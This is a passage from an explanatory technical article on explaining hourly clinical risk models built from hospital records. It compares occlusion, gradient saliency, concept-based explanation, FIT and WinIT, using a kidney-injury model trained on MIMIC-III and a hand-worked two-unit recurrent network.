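# Occlusion, Gradient Saliency and Concept-Based Explanations for Clinical Predictions over Time

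## Hourly risk prediction from hospital records, and the two kinds of explanation

Continuous risk prediction uses a statistical model to estimate repeatedly, during a hospital stay, how likely a patient is to suffer a particular harm in the next day or two. The model takes in the electronic health record as staff update it with laboratory results, vital signs, drug orders and procedures, and every hour it returns a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score rises, a doctor can stop a drug or order a test before the harm shows. But the score comes with no explanation, and the model may have tens of millions of learned weights, far too many for anyone to find the reasons by inspecting them.

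Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain a prediction after the model has made it. Occlusion replaces one input with a neutral value and records how much the risk changes. Gradient saliency measures how fast the risk changes with a very small change in one input. Concept-based explanation looks inside the model for a clinical state, such as kidney stress from a drug, that no single input records. In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (2020), Mincu, Baur and colleagues at Google and DeepMind applied all three to one model that predicts kidney injury in intensive care, which makes the methods easier to compare.

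### From the chart to an hourly series

A hospital chart is an irregular list of events. A nurse notes a heart rate at 14:05, the laboratory returns a potassium result at 14:40, and a doctor orders an antibiotic at 16:10. An hourly model needs a regular grid, so Mincu and colleagues cut each admission into one-hour steps and gave every step the same long list of slots. The potassium slot holds that hour's result, or the median if there are several. The researchers clipped each variable at its 1st and 99th percentiles and then standardised it, so that 0 stands for the population average and 1 for a value one standard deviation above it. They turned categorical entries into 0/1 slots, one per category, and left out free-text notes.

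Each numerical slot is paired with a presence indicator, which is 1 if staff recorded that measurement in that hour and 0 if they did not. Without it, a zero in the potassium slot could mean either an average potassium level or no potassium test. Many models fill gaps by imputation, for example by carrying the last known value forward, but Mincu and colleagues imputed nothing. The indicator is also informative in itself, because doctors tend to order a test when something worries them. Models can represent missing measurements in other ways. For example, GRU-D, one of the baseline models in *LLM4EHR* (2026), also takes as input the time since each variable's last observation.

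The 2020 model had 70,770 inputs, of which 32,170 were numerical and 38,600 binary. The total is so large because the researchers kept the chart's own fields, including some as narrow as the appearance of a patient's vomit. Almost all of these inputs are empty at any given hour. The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports a mean of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory results per admission and a median hospital stay of 6.9 days, or roughly 30 entries an hour. If each entry fills a value input and its indicator, about 60 of the 70,770 inputs are filled, fewer than one in a thousand. This estimate is rough because it mixes a mean with a median and ignores drug orders, and charting is certainly denser in intensive care than on an ordinary ward. But even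 if all those entries were made during the median intensive care stay of 2.1 days, more than 99% of the inputs would still be empty.

### How a recurrent network turns the series into a risk

A recurrent network reads the series one hour at a time and carries a summary of the past forward. The summary is a vector of numbers, the hidden state (also called the activation). At hour t the network computes a new state from the old state and the new inputs, and then a risk from the new state:

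a_t = g(a_(t-1), x_t)

p_t = sigmoid(w · a_t + b)

Here x_t is the list of all inputs for hour t and a_t is the hidden state. Training determines the function g, the weights w and the constant b: an algorithm compares each predicted risk with what then happened to the patient and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(-z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1.

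Because a_(t-1) depends on every earlier hour, a drug the patient received on Monday can still raise the predicted risk on Wednesday, even if Wednesday's inputs don't record it. How long this effect lasts depends on g. The two most common designs, the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), contain gates, which are small computations that use the current inputs and the previous state to set how much of that state carries over to the next hour.

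### Acute kidney injury and the 2020 model

Acute kidney injury (AKI) is a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors detect it mainly through creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less. Under the 2012 guideline from Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO), a patient has AKI if serum creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dl within 48 hours, for example from 1.0 to 1.3 mg/dl, or to at least 1.5 times the patient's baseline within 7 days. A patient also has AKI if urine output stays below 0.5 ml per kilogram of body weight per hour for six hours.

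*Predictive model for acute kidney injury in critical patients with pulmonary embolism* gives the full criteria for the three stages of severity. By creatinine alone, stage 1 covers 1.5 to 1.9 times baseline (or the absolute rise within 48 hours), stage 2 covers 2.0 to 2.9 times, and stage 3 begins at three times. The definition may soon expand to include abnormalities of kidney structure as well as function. Under a draft that KDIGO (2026) released for public review, a biomarker of tissue damage could count. The 2020 study took its labels from creatinine under the 2012 criteria. Creatinine is therefore both an input to the model and the measure that defines the outcome, so any sensible explanation of the model should give it some weight.

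For every hour of an admission, the model estimates the probability of AKI of stage 1 or worse within the next 48 hours. Mincu and colleagues trained it on MIMIC-III, whose records come from a single Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They report 47,296 patients aged 18 or over, split 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets. That figure can hardly be a count of people and is most likely a count of admissions. Johnson and colleagues count only 38,597 distinct patients aged 16 or over in the whole database, with 49,785 hospital admissions between them, and Roy and Mincu (2021), in *Multi-task Prediction of Organ Dysfunction in ICUs*, found 36,498 adults in the same database. If the researchers also split the data by admission, some people would appear in both the training and test sets, which would make the model look slightly more accurate than it is.

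The network has two embedding layers of 400 units, which compress the 70,770 inputs into a shorter vector, followed by three recurrent layers. The first embedding layer alone needs about 28 million weights if it connects to every input. The main text describes the recurrent layers as LSTM cells, but the supplement describes them as GRU cells with 200 units per layer.

The model's accuracy on the test set was moderate, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.798. Given one random hour that was followed by AKI within 48 hours and another that was not, the model assigns the first a higher risk about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Mincu and colleagues cite AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.74 for two earlier models on other hospitals' records and 0.80 to 0.95 for a third, but warn that the comparison is only approximate because the data and time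 horizons differ.

AUROC can be high even when most alarms are false, because hours without AKI greatly outnumber hours before it. For rare outcomes, Roy and Mincu prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged hours that were followed by AKI, recall is the share of pre-AKI hours that the model flagged, and the AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. For the same 48-hour task, the 2020 paper reports an AUPRC of 0.491 in the main text and 44.6% in the supplement. In a breakdown by sex, the model has an AUPRC of 0.595 for women and 0.581 for men, with AUROCs of 0.862 and 0.845, all well above the overall figures. Most likely, the paper mixes results from more than one trained version of the network, or from more than one selection of patients. This doesn't undermine the methods, but a reader cannot be sure that the network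 behind a given explanation is the one with the AUROC of 0.798.

In 2020 a recurrent network was the natural choice for this task, but it is now one of several options. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, name three dominant families: recurrent models, attention-based models such as transformers (which look back at all earlier time steps directly instead of relying on a running summary), and hybrids of the two. Of the 14 models for forecasting intensive care measurements in *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026), only two are recurrent networks. The others include several transformers, a state-space model and two general-purpose forecasters that need no training on hospital data.

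Newer designs do not always perform better. When Fan and colleagues predicted death in hospital on MIMIC-IV, the successor database, their recurrent model reached an AUPRC of 0.687 and their transformer 0.613. The hourly grid itself is more open to question. *Cross-Representation Benchmarking in Time-Series Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) found that models that read the record as a stream of coded events, and language models that read it as text, outperformed grid-based models on average. However, the grid-based models in that comparison used a limited set of variables that was not tuned to the task. The 2020 model, with its 70,770 inputs, did not have this limitation.

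### Two questions about one prediction

Suppose the model puts a patient's risk at 0.66 this hour. A doctor may want to know which recorded inputs contributed to that estimate, such as the latest creatinine, the heart rate, or the fact that someone ordered a particular drug. A feature attribution gives a score for each input at each time step. Fan and colleagues define it formally. For a model f and an input x with d entries, an attribution is a list of d numbers, each giving the importance of one entry of x to the prediction f(x). For the 2020 model, one week of one patient's record has nearly 12 million entries, most of them empty, so in practice a doctor would see a ranking of only the top few.

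Such a ranking can be correct but hard to use. Infection, for example, appears in a record as a fever, a fast pulse, a raised white cell count, a blood culture and an antibiotic order, spread over many hours. If infection affects the model's prediction, that effect may be divided among dozens of inputs, none of them ranked high or labelled "infection". Mincu and colleagues gave this as their main reason for going beyond single inputs. An earlier approach had grouped inputs using an ontology of diagnoses, but hospitals usually record diagnoses at the end of an admission, too late to help explain hourly predictions.

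A concept-based explanation starts from the clinical state. The user picks patients who show it and comparable patients who do not, then tests whether the network's hidden state differs between the two groups in a consistent direction and whether moving along that direction changes the predicted risk. In the equations above, feature attribution treats p_t as a function of the inputs x, while a concept-based method treats it as a function of the hidden state a_t. A concept therefore need not correspond to any input, and the explanation, unlike feature attribution, depends on which example patients the user chooses.

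Either kind of explanation can be local or global. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as one patient's risk at 3 a.m., and is what a doctor at the bedside needs. A global explanation averages over many patients and hours, and is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to install the model. The two can disagree. An input that raises the predicted risk in half of patients and lowers it in the other half can have large local scores but a global average near zero, unless the average is taken over absolute values. Similarly, a drug that few patients receive may have the largest scores for those patients but rank very low across the hospital.

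Both kinds of explanation describe how the model calculates risk, not what is happening in the patient's kidneys. A high score for a drug order means the predicted risk depends on the order being in the record. The drug may have harmed the kidneys, or doctors may give it to patients who are already very ill.

### A network with two units

A network small enough to compute by hand has all the parts described so far. It has two inputs, the standardised creatinine x and a presence indicator d for a kidney-toxic drug, and its hidden state consists of two numbers, r and m, which both start at zero. Round numbers stand in for learned weights:

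r_t = tanh(0.8 r_(t-1) + x_t)

m_t = 0.9 m_(t-1) + d_t

p_t = sigmoid(2 r_t + m_t - 2)

The first unit, r, tracks creatinine. Each hour it keeps part of its old value and adds the new measurement, and the tanh function limits the result to between -1 and 1. The second unit, m, tracks doses of the drug. It rises by 1 when the patient receives a dose and then loses a tenth of its value every hour. In the example, the patient receives the drug only in hour 1, while creatinine rises steadily from the population average.

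| Hour | Creatinine x | Drug d | Predicted risk p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.66 |

In hour 1, creatinine is average, so r = 0. The drug sets m = 1, and the risk is sigmoid(0 + 1 - 2) = 0.27. By hour 4, r has reached 0.976 and m has decayed to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, which gives sigmoid(1.952 + 0.729 - 2) = 0.66. Creatinine rises as much between hours 3 and 4 as in the hour before, but the risk hardly changes because r is already close to its maximum of 1 and m, the memory of the drug, is decaying.

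At hour 4 the drug input is 0, as it would be for a patient who had never received the drug. Only m still contains information about the exposure. A feature attribution that scores only the current hour's inputs therefore has no drug entry to score, and it would have to include the inputs from hour 1 to cover the drug. A concept-based method can look for the exposure in the hidden state at hour 4, provided someone has chosen to test for it.

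## Computing occlusion scores at each time step

Occlusion comes from image recognition, where researchers covered part of a picture and measured how much the classifier's output changed. In an hourly hospital record, the covered part is a single cell: one input in one hour. For input i at hour t, Mincu and colleagues compute

o_(i,t) = F_t(x) - F_t(x with x_(i,t) = b)

F_t(x), written p_t above, is the model's predicted risk at hour t for the record x. The baseline b is the value that stands for a missing or uninformative input. A positive score means the reading raised the predicted risk compared with the baseline, so a score of 0.05 is an increase of five percentage points. A negative score means the reading lowered the risk.

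The method runs the network up to hour t-1, stores the hidden state a_(t-1), and computes the risk p_t from the actual readings. It then replaces one input's entry in hour t with the baseline b and recomputes the risk from the same stored state. The difference between the two risks is that input's score. The method restores the entry before moving on to the next input. The baseline is always 0, which means "not recorded" for a presence indicator and the population average for a numerical input. Mincu and colleagues score only the inputs present in that hour, which reduces the number to score from 70,770 to roughly the 60 estimated earlier.

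For a global ranking, they average each input's scores across patients and time steps. They don't say whether an hour without the input counts as a zero, which makes a large difference for rare inputs. If a device appears in one hour out of a thousand and adds 0.02 to the risk in that hour, its average is 0.02 over the hours with an entry but 0.00002 over all hours. Rarely charted items are near the top of the 2020 ranking, so the average most likely leaves out the empty hours. If so, the ranking shows how much an input matters when it appears, regardless of how often that happens.

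The step-by-step scheme came from an earlier kidney-injury model, which DeepMind researchers published in *Nature* in 2019. They trained it on the records of 703,782 adults from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and used occlusion to study which inputs affected its predictions. The model also returned a list of the most salient clinical features with each prediction. Its time steps were six hours long, so occluding one cell could remove several successive readings of the same vital sign, more than it would in an hourly model.

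### What stays in the hidden state

An occlusion score measures how the prediction changes when we remove one hour's reading but keep the hidden state from earlier hours. A creatinine score at 3 a.m. therefore measures what the latest result added to a hidden state that already included earlier results, not the total importance of creatinine to the 3 a.m. prediction.

In the two-unit network, the risk at hour 4 is 0.664. To score that hour's creatinine reading, we set x to 0 and keep r = 0.879 from hour 3. The new r is tanh(0.8 × 0.879 + 0) = 0.606 instead of 0.976, and the risk becomes sigmoid(1.212 + 0.729 - 2) = 0.485. The occlusion score is 0.664 - 0.485 = 0.179.

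The drug gets no score at hour 4 because its only dose came in hour 1. But if we remove that dose from the record and rerun the network, m stays at 0 throughout and the hour-4 risk falls by 0.176, so the dose affects that risk almost exactly as much as the latest creatinine result does.

Real records have the same problem. Gille et al. (2025), in *Multivariable Serum Creatinine Forecasting for Acute Kidney Injury Detection*, point out that the critical reading of a variable may be far in the past, followed by many readings of other variables. This is usual in drug-induced kidney injury, because creatinine takes time to build up after the damage.

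### Choices that change the scores

Setting a numerical input to 0 replaces the patient's result with the average result rather than removing it. If a patient's potassium is exactly average, its score is 0 however heavily the network relies on potassium. The average is also taken over intensive care patients, whose creatinine is probably higher than a healthy person's, so a healthy result tends to get a negative score. Other baselines are just as defensible and give different scores. For example, if the baseline is the patient's previous result, the score measures the effect of the change since the last test.

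Mincu and colleagues occlude a test's value and its presence indicator one at a time. Setting the value to 0 while the indicator stays at 1 represents a test with an average result. Setting the indicator to 0 instead, with the value still at 2.1, leaves a result for a test that nobody ran. That combination never occurs in the training data, so part of the indicator's score may be the network's response to a nonsensical input. Removing the test means setting both to 0 together, and the resulting score may not equal the sum of the two separate scores. Mincu and colleagues warn in a footnote that nobody had studied in depth how occlusion and gradients behave on sparse data that mix binary and numerical inputs.

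Occlusion can understate the importance of correlated tests. Urea, like creatinine, builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less. If the network has learned to respond to either one, the predicted risk stays high when only one is removed, so both get low scores even though removing both would lower the risk sharply. Occlusion can therefore understate the very problems that staff have documented in several ways. Successive readings of one test overlap in the same way. In the worked example, r is still 0.606 after the hour-4 creatinine reading is removed, because the readings from hours 2 and 3 remain.

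Replacing one of two correlated values can also produce an impossible combination, such as when a patient in shock is given an average systolic pressure while the mean arterial pressure stays at 50. In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) repeat the common criticism that substituted values can be implausible for the individual patient, in which case the explanation doesn't reflect how the model normally behaves.

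One remedy for the overlap is to remove a whole window of readings at once. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (Sood and Craven, 2021) does this with a method called TIME. It replaces a patient's values for one input over a run of hours with another patient's values for the same hours, and measures how much the model's error grows on average. A search then narrows the run to the hours that account for most of the effect. On 100 simulated datasets, TIME found 92% of the time steps that mattered, and 5% of the steps it reported did not matter. Permuting one time step at a time found 82%, with 18% of its reported steps not mattering, and took four times as long. The simulation favoured TIME because each relevant input mattered over a single unbroken window, as the method assumes.

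Sood and Craven also applied TIME to an LSTM that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care in MIMIC-III. TIME selected 31 of the 76 inputs, and the important windows were nearly always near the end of the 48 hours. When they retrained the network on only those inputs and windows, its AUROC was 0.836, compared with 0.838 for the original and an average of 0.801 for random selections of 31 inputs and windows. At least for this task, recent readings contain most of the information the model needs, so scoring only the current hour is somewhat less of a drawback. However, TIME gives only global explanations, and swapping in another patient's values still breaks the correlations between different tests.

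The amount of computation required limits joint removal. Occlusion within the same hour needs only about 10,000 extra one-hour computations for a week in hospital with 60 filled inputs an hour. Scoring every reading for its effect on every later hour as well takes about 850,000, because the network must run forward from each removed reading to the end of the week. Removing combinations of inputs adds even more, since 60 inputs form 1,770 pairs in a single hour. KernelSHAP and LIME, two widely used methods, run the model on many copies of a record with different combinations of inputs altered, and Fan and colleagues found them computationally infeasible for clinical time series. *DynSurvX* (2026), which introduces a method for explaining survival predictions, likewise notes that scoring inputs and times jointly takes too much computation to repeat at every new prediction horizon.

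### FIT: filling in the other readings

Feature Importance in Time (FIT), the method of Tonekaboni and colleagues, replaces the fixed baseline with values that are plausible for the patient. It also keeps one reading and hides the rest of the hour, the reverse of occlusion. A reading is important if it alone can reproduce the change in the prediction since the previous time step.

FIT first needs a generator, a second recurrent network that learns from the same records to predict the next hour's measurements from the past. The generator returns a probability distribution that includes the correlations between measurements, so that a high creatinine makes a high urea more likely. To score reading S at hour t, FIT then computes three predictions:

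- P_t, the prediction from all readings up to hour t.
- P_(t-1), the prediction from one hour earlier.
- P_S, the prediction when S is the only known reading of hour t. FIT draws the other readings repeatedly from the generator, given the patient's past and S, runs the model on each draw and averages the results.

The score is the difference between two distances:

I(S,t) = KL(P_t || P_(t-1)) - KL(P_t || P_S)

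KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For two risks p and q, it equals p ln(p/q) + (1-p) ln((1-p)/(1-q)), which is 0 when they are the same. The first term is the shift in the prediction since the last hour, and the second is the part of that shift that S does not explain. If S alone reproduces the new prediction, the second term is 0 and the score equals the full shift. If S adds nothing, the two terms are equal and the score is 0. A negative score means that S alone would have moved the prediction further from the model's actual new prediction.

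Tonekaboni and colleagues first tested FIT on simulated data, where the right answer is known. In the Spike dataset, each record has three series of 80 steps, and the label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in a particular series. A perfect explanation ranks the cell containing that spike above the other 239. FIT scored an AUPRC of 0.866, where 1 is perfect. Plain occlusion did slightly better, scoring 0.894 when it used uniformly random numbers as replacements and 0.932 when it drew them from the values in the data.

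FIT outperformed occlusion in a harder simulation, State, in which a hidden condition switches over time and determines which series affects the label. FIT scored 0.171, and the better version of occlusion scored 0.025. But the researchers counted a cell as important only at the moment of the switch, which is close to FIT's definition of importance. Several other methods identified the right series but scored lower because they kept highlighting it after the switch.

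The clinical results were mixed. In a deletion test on MIMIC-III, the researchers removed each patient's 50 highest-ranked readings and measured how much the model's AUROC fell. For a model that predicts death within 48 hours, it fell by 0.133 with FIT's ranking and by 0.095 with occlusion's, though the error ranges overlap. For a model that predicts treatments such as ventilation, occlusion did slightly better, with a drop of 0.058 compared with 0.050 for FIT. Both tests used only patients with large changes in risk or a high predicted chance of treatment, and selecting for large changes in risk suits a method that explains changes, as FIT does.

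A doctor may find this focus on change awkward. If a patient's risk stays at 0.9 from one hour to the next, the first term of the formula is 0 and no reading can get a positive score. In the worked example, the risk moves only from 0.64 to 0.66 between hours 3 and 4, so FIT has almost no change to attribute at hour 4, while occlusion gives creatinine a score of 0.179. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) applied FIT to predictions of circulatory failure in five-minute steps and found that the importance of an input jumped abruptly from step to step, unlike the smooth trends usual in intensive care data. FIT's focus on change may be one reason for these jumps.

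FIT would also be hard to apply to the 2020 model. FIT's clinical tests used 28 vital signs and laboratory measurements. With 70,770 inputs, the generator would have to produce a table of correlations with about 2.5 billion distinct entries for every hour. Tonekaboni and colleagues observe that as the number of inputs grows without limit, the score of any single input goes to 0, because no single reading can reproduce the prediction. FIT also scores a reading only for its effect in the same time step, so it would not measure the later effects of the drug dose from hour 1.

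### WinIT: credit for later predictions

Windowed Feature Importance in Time (WinIT) addresses the delay. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, start from the difficulty that removing a single reading removes little information if the next reading of the same test says much the same. They therefore compare two removals. To find how much the reading of input S at hour a matters to the prediction at a later hour b, WinIT proceeds as follows:

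1. Remove S from every hour from a to b, fill the gap with values from a generator that has seen only the hours before a, and record how much the prediction at hour b changes.
2. Do the same from hour a+1 to b, so that the reading at hour a stays in the record.
3. Subtract the second change from the first.

The subtraction leaves the part that depends on the reading at hour a. If a equals b, there is nothing to subtract, and the score is ordinary occlusion with a generated baseline. To give each reading a single score, WinIT averages the results over the predictions from hour a onwards, up to a fixed window of N hours.

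For example, suppose for simplicity that the generator always fills in "no dose" for the drug in the two-unit network. Removing the drug from hours 1 to 4 changes the hour-4 risk by 0.176. Removing it from only hours 2 to 4 doesn't change it, because the patient had no dose in those hours, so the dose at hour 1 gets the whole 0.176.

To test this on a trained network, Leung and colleagues made a version of Spike in which the label changes two steps after the spike. The table gives each method's AUPRC alongside the earlier results from the FIT study.

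| Method | Spike, FIT study | Spike, WinIT study | Delayed Spike, WinIT study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, uniform random replacement | 0.894 | 0.187 | 0.005 |
| Occlusion, replacement from the data | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.005 |
| FIT | 0.866 | 0.803 | 0.002 |
| WinIT | not tested | 1.000 | 0.996 |

With a delay of two steps, occlusion and FIT fail, while WinIT still finds the right cell almost every time. WinIT's accuracy rose steeply as the window grew to three steps, the shortest that covers the delay, and then levelled off. The researchers designed this dataset to expose the weakness, so the result does not show how common it is in hospital data. The choice of baseline also needs care. In the table, occlusion with uniform random replacements scored 0.894 in one study and 0.187 in the other on the same benchmark, with a wide spread between repeated runs in the second. The two studies nearly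 agree when the replacements come from the data.

On real records the gap is much smaller. Leung and colleagues trained a one-layer GRU to predict death from 48 hours of MIMIC-III data and removed the 50 highest-ranked readings per patient. AUROC fell by 0.099 with WinIT's ranking, 0.073 with FIT's and 0.067 with occlusion's. The next-largest drop after WinIT's was 0.082, with Dynamask, which learns a mask over the whole record. WinIT's ranking still produced the largest drop under all three rules the researchers tried for removing a reading, and when they replaced the GRU with other types of network.

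WinIT's generator fills in the missing test from the patient's past alone, ignoring other results from the same hours, so it can still pair a normal urea with a very high creatinine. At the bedside, the averaged score is also of limited use for the newest readings, because the later predictions it averages over do not exist yet. The unaveraged version suits a doctor better, since it can fix b at the current hour and score earlier readings for their effect on the present risk. The window must still reach back far enough to include the relevant events. Leung and colleagues used ten hours in their main experiments, and with that setting a kidney-toxic painkiller from the previous morning receives no score. Run time grows in proportion to the window, so covering two days would take about five times as long as a ten-hour window.

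## Computing gradient scores at each time step

Gradient saliency leaves every reading in place and uses the slope of the predicted risk. For input i at hour t and a prediction at hour t1, the gradient is

g_(i,t) = ∂F_t1(x) / ∂x_(i,t)

where F_t1(x) is the predicted risk at hour t1. A gradient of 0.02 means that raising the reading by 0.1 would raise the risk by about 0.002. For larger changes the estimate can be far off, because the network's response is curved.

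Gradients take little computation. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, starts from one predicted risk and works backwards through the network. A single pass gives the gradient of that risk with respect to every input in every earlier hour. For all the hourly predictions of a week in hospital, this takes about 14,000 one-hour steps, while occlusion takes 850,000 to score every reading for every later hour.

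### From gradients to a ranking

Mincu and colleagues set t = t1, so they computed the instantaneous gradient, which scores only the inputs from the same hour as the prediction. Backpropagation also provides gradients for earlier hours, but they did not use these. This choice matches their occlusion scheme. They probably weren't trying to save computation, since their training procedure already sent gradients back through as many as 128 hours. They then took the absolute value of each gradient, normalised the scores within each time step, and averaged them over time steps and patients.

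Each stage discards some information. Setting t = t1 removes the history, so yesterday's drug can't appear in today's scores.

Taking absolute values removes the sign, so an input whose increase would raise the risk looks the same as one whose increase would lower it. This is useful before averaging across patients, because positive and negative gradients would otherwise cancel. At the bedside, though, the direction matters, and *DeltaSHAP*, a 2025 method for explaining changes between consecutive risk predictions, lists it as a clinical need alongside the size of the score. But even a signed gradient doesn't show whether a reading has raised the risk. If a patient's blood pressure is low and its gradient is negative, a still lower pressure would raise the risk, so the low reading has probably raised it too. To estimate a reading's contribution, we would have to multiply the gradient by the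 difference between the reading and a baseline.

Normalising the scores removes their scale. Mincu and colleagues don't give the formula, but if the scores in each hour add up to 1, an hour in which no input could change the predicted risk much counts as much as an hour in which one input could change it a lot. Averaging the scores across patients and hours then hides how they differ from one patient or hour to another.

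The units also differ between inputs. For a laboratory value, the gradient is the change in risk per standard deviation. For a presence indicator, such as one for a drug order, it is the change in risk per whole step from 0 to 1, extrapolated from a much smaller change. The network was trained only on indicators of exactly 0 or 1, so the slope near 1 may not predict the effect of removing the order.

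### Saturation

In the two-unit network, the gradient of the hour-4 risk with respect to the hour-4 creatinine is a product of three factors:

∂p_4/∂x_4 = p_4(1 - p_4) × 2 × (1 - r_4²) = 0.223 × 2 × 0.048 = 0.021

The first factor is the slope of the sigmoid, the second is the weight on r, and the third is the slope of the tanh function. Because r is 0.976, close to its limit of 1, the tanh curve is almost flat and the third factor makes the gradient small, an effect called saturation.

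Occlusion gives the same reading a score of 0.179. Part of the gap comes from the units, because the gradient is per standard deviation and the reading is 1.5 standard deviations above the baseline. But even 1.5 times the gradient is less than a fifth of the occlusion score. Both scores are correct, because a slightly higher creatinine would hardly change the risk, while an average creatinine would lower it a great deal. The change from 1.5 to 0 crosses the steep part of the curve. Gradient scores can therefore fall as a result becomes more abnormal, which is a problem for doctors. In hour 1, by contrast, creatinine is exactly average, so its occlusion score is 0, but the gradient is large because the tanh curve is steepest there.

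The gradient can even be zero for the only input that affects the output. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) repeats a standard example, F(x) = 1 - max(0, 1 - x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although returning x to a baseline of 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

The patient received no dose of the drug at hour 4, but the network's gradient for the drug input is still 0.223, about ten times that of creatinine. The 2020 study scores only inputs present in the hour, so it leaves the drug out. If absent inputs counted, the drug would rank first. Its gradient is useful as a warning about giving another dose now, but it doesn't explain why the risk is already 0.66. In a model with 70,770 inputs, more than 99% of them empty, scoring the absent ones could fill the top of the ranking with things that never happened to the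 patient.

A researcher can also take the gradient of the logit, the number that enters the sigmoid, instead of the gradient of the risk. The two are related by

gradient of the risk = p(1 - p) × gradient of the logit

The factor p(1 - p) is 0.25 when the risk is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when it is 0.99. It is the same for every input to a given prediction, so it doesn't change how those inputs rank, but it does affect comparisons between hours. Gradients of the risk give the most weight to hours when the risk is near 0.5. Mincu and colleagues differentiated the sigmoid output and note that it flattens away from the decision boundary. This choice probably made no difference to their ranking of inputs. If they normalised by dividing by the hour's total, the common factor cancels. The logit is better for comparing a patient's readings across hours when the risk is already close to 1, but it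 removes only the saturation of the final sigmoid. In the example, the factor of 0.048 from the tanh unit remains.

### Why the scores of earlier readings fade

Backpropagation can also score inputs from earlier hours, which the instantaneous gradient leaves out. For the risk at hour 4, the creatinine readings from hours 3, 2 and 1 have gradients of 0.0039, 0.0024 and 0.0020, compared with 0.021 for the reading at hour 4. The dose from hour 1 has a gradient of 0.163, close to the 0.176 fall in risk when we remove the dose and rerun the network.

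The dose keeps its score and the creatinine readings lose theirs because of how each unit passes its state on. By the chain rule, the gradient for an earlier hour t is

∂p_T/∂x_t = ∂p_T/∂a_T × (∂a_T/∂a_(T-1) × ... × ∂a_(t+1)/∂a_t) × ∂a_t/∂x_t

The bracket contains one state-to-state derivative for every hour between the reading and the prediction. For the drug unit m, this derivative is always 0.9, so after three hours 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 of the effect remains, and multiplying by 0.223 gives 0.163. For the creatinine unit r, the derivative is 0.8 × (1 - r_t²), which is at most 0.8 and only 0.038 at hour 4. The gradient for every creatinine reading before hour 4 is multiplied by that 0.038.

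Over a long stay, the product usually shrinks towards zero, but it can also grow. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) analyses a model whose hidden state changes by the same matrix A at every step. The gradient for a reading k steps back then contains A to the power k. If A shrinks the state, only recent inputs get high scores, and if A enlarges it, the oldest inputs get the highest scores.

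LSTMs have gates that were designed to slow this decay during training. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, examined whether the gates also preserve saliency. An LSTM keeps its long-term memory in a cell state c_t, which it updates as

c_t = f_t × c_(t-1) + i_t × (new content)

The forget gate f_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much old memory remains, and the input gate i_t sets how much new content enters. The output gate o_t sets how much of the memory c_t appears in the hidden state. Ismail and colleagues differentiated one hidden state with respect to the previous one. Most of the terms contain a weight matrix, and over many steps these terms shrink toward zero if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1. The remainder is approximately o_t × (1 - tanh²(c_t)) × f_t.

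This expression probably exaggerates the fading because it applies the output gate at every step. The cell state passes from step to step through the forget gate alone, and its values go through the output gate only when the network uses them. How fast the gradient fades still depends on the forget gate. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, 8% of a reading's gradient is left after 24 hourly steps. At 0.99, 79% is left, and at 0.5 almost none is.

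A faded score can be correct. If the network has lost all information about Monday's creatinine by Wednesday, that reading should get a score near zero. To show that the scores are misleading, we need a network that demonstrably uses early information that still gets no saliency.

Ismail and colleagues built such a case from artificial records, each with 100 inputs over 100 time steps of random noise. In one block of inputs and steps, they added 1 to every value for records of the first class and subtracted 1 for records of the second. The network predicts the class after the last step, and a good saliency map should highlight the block. The table shows the results for an ordinary LSTM and for their modified version. The overlap measure, weighted Jaccard similarity, is 0 if the map misses the informative values entirely. Even a perfect map would score below 1, because the measure compares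 the map with the whole record, including the noise.

| Informative steps | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Modified LSTM accuracy | Modified LSTM overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The middle row matters most. The LSTM classified 98.6% of records correctly, which it could do only by using the block, yet its saliency map had no measurable overlap with the block. The top row is much less informative because the LSTM did hardly better than guessing. It had not learned to use the block, so there was no reason to expect the map to highlight it.

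Brain scans gave similar evidence. The researchers trained networks to identify which task a person was doing from a recording that covered the task and then a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so the rest period contains no useful information. Even so, more than 70% of the inputs in the top tenth by LSTM saliency came from it. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the inputs picked out by the modified network's saliency lowered it by 6%, so the modified network's saliency was a better guide to what the LSTM used than the LSTM's own saliency.

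The scores of earlier readings can fade in other kinds of network too. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* found nearly empty gradient maps for past time steps in a transformer.

### Changing the network or its training

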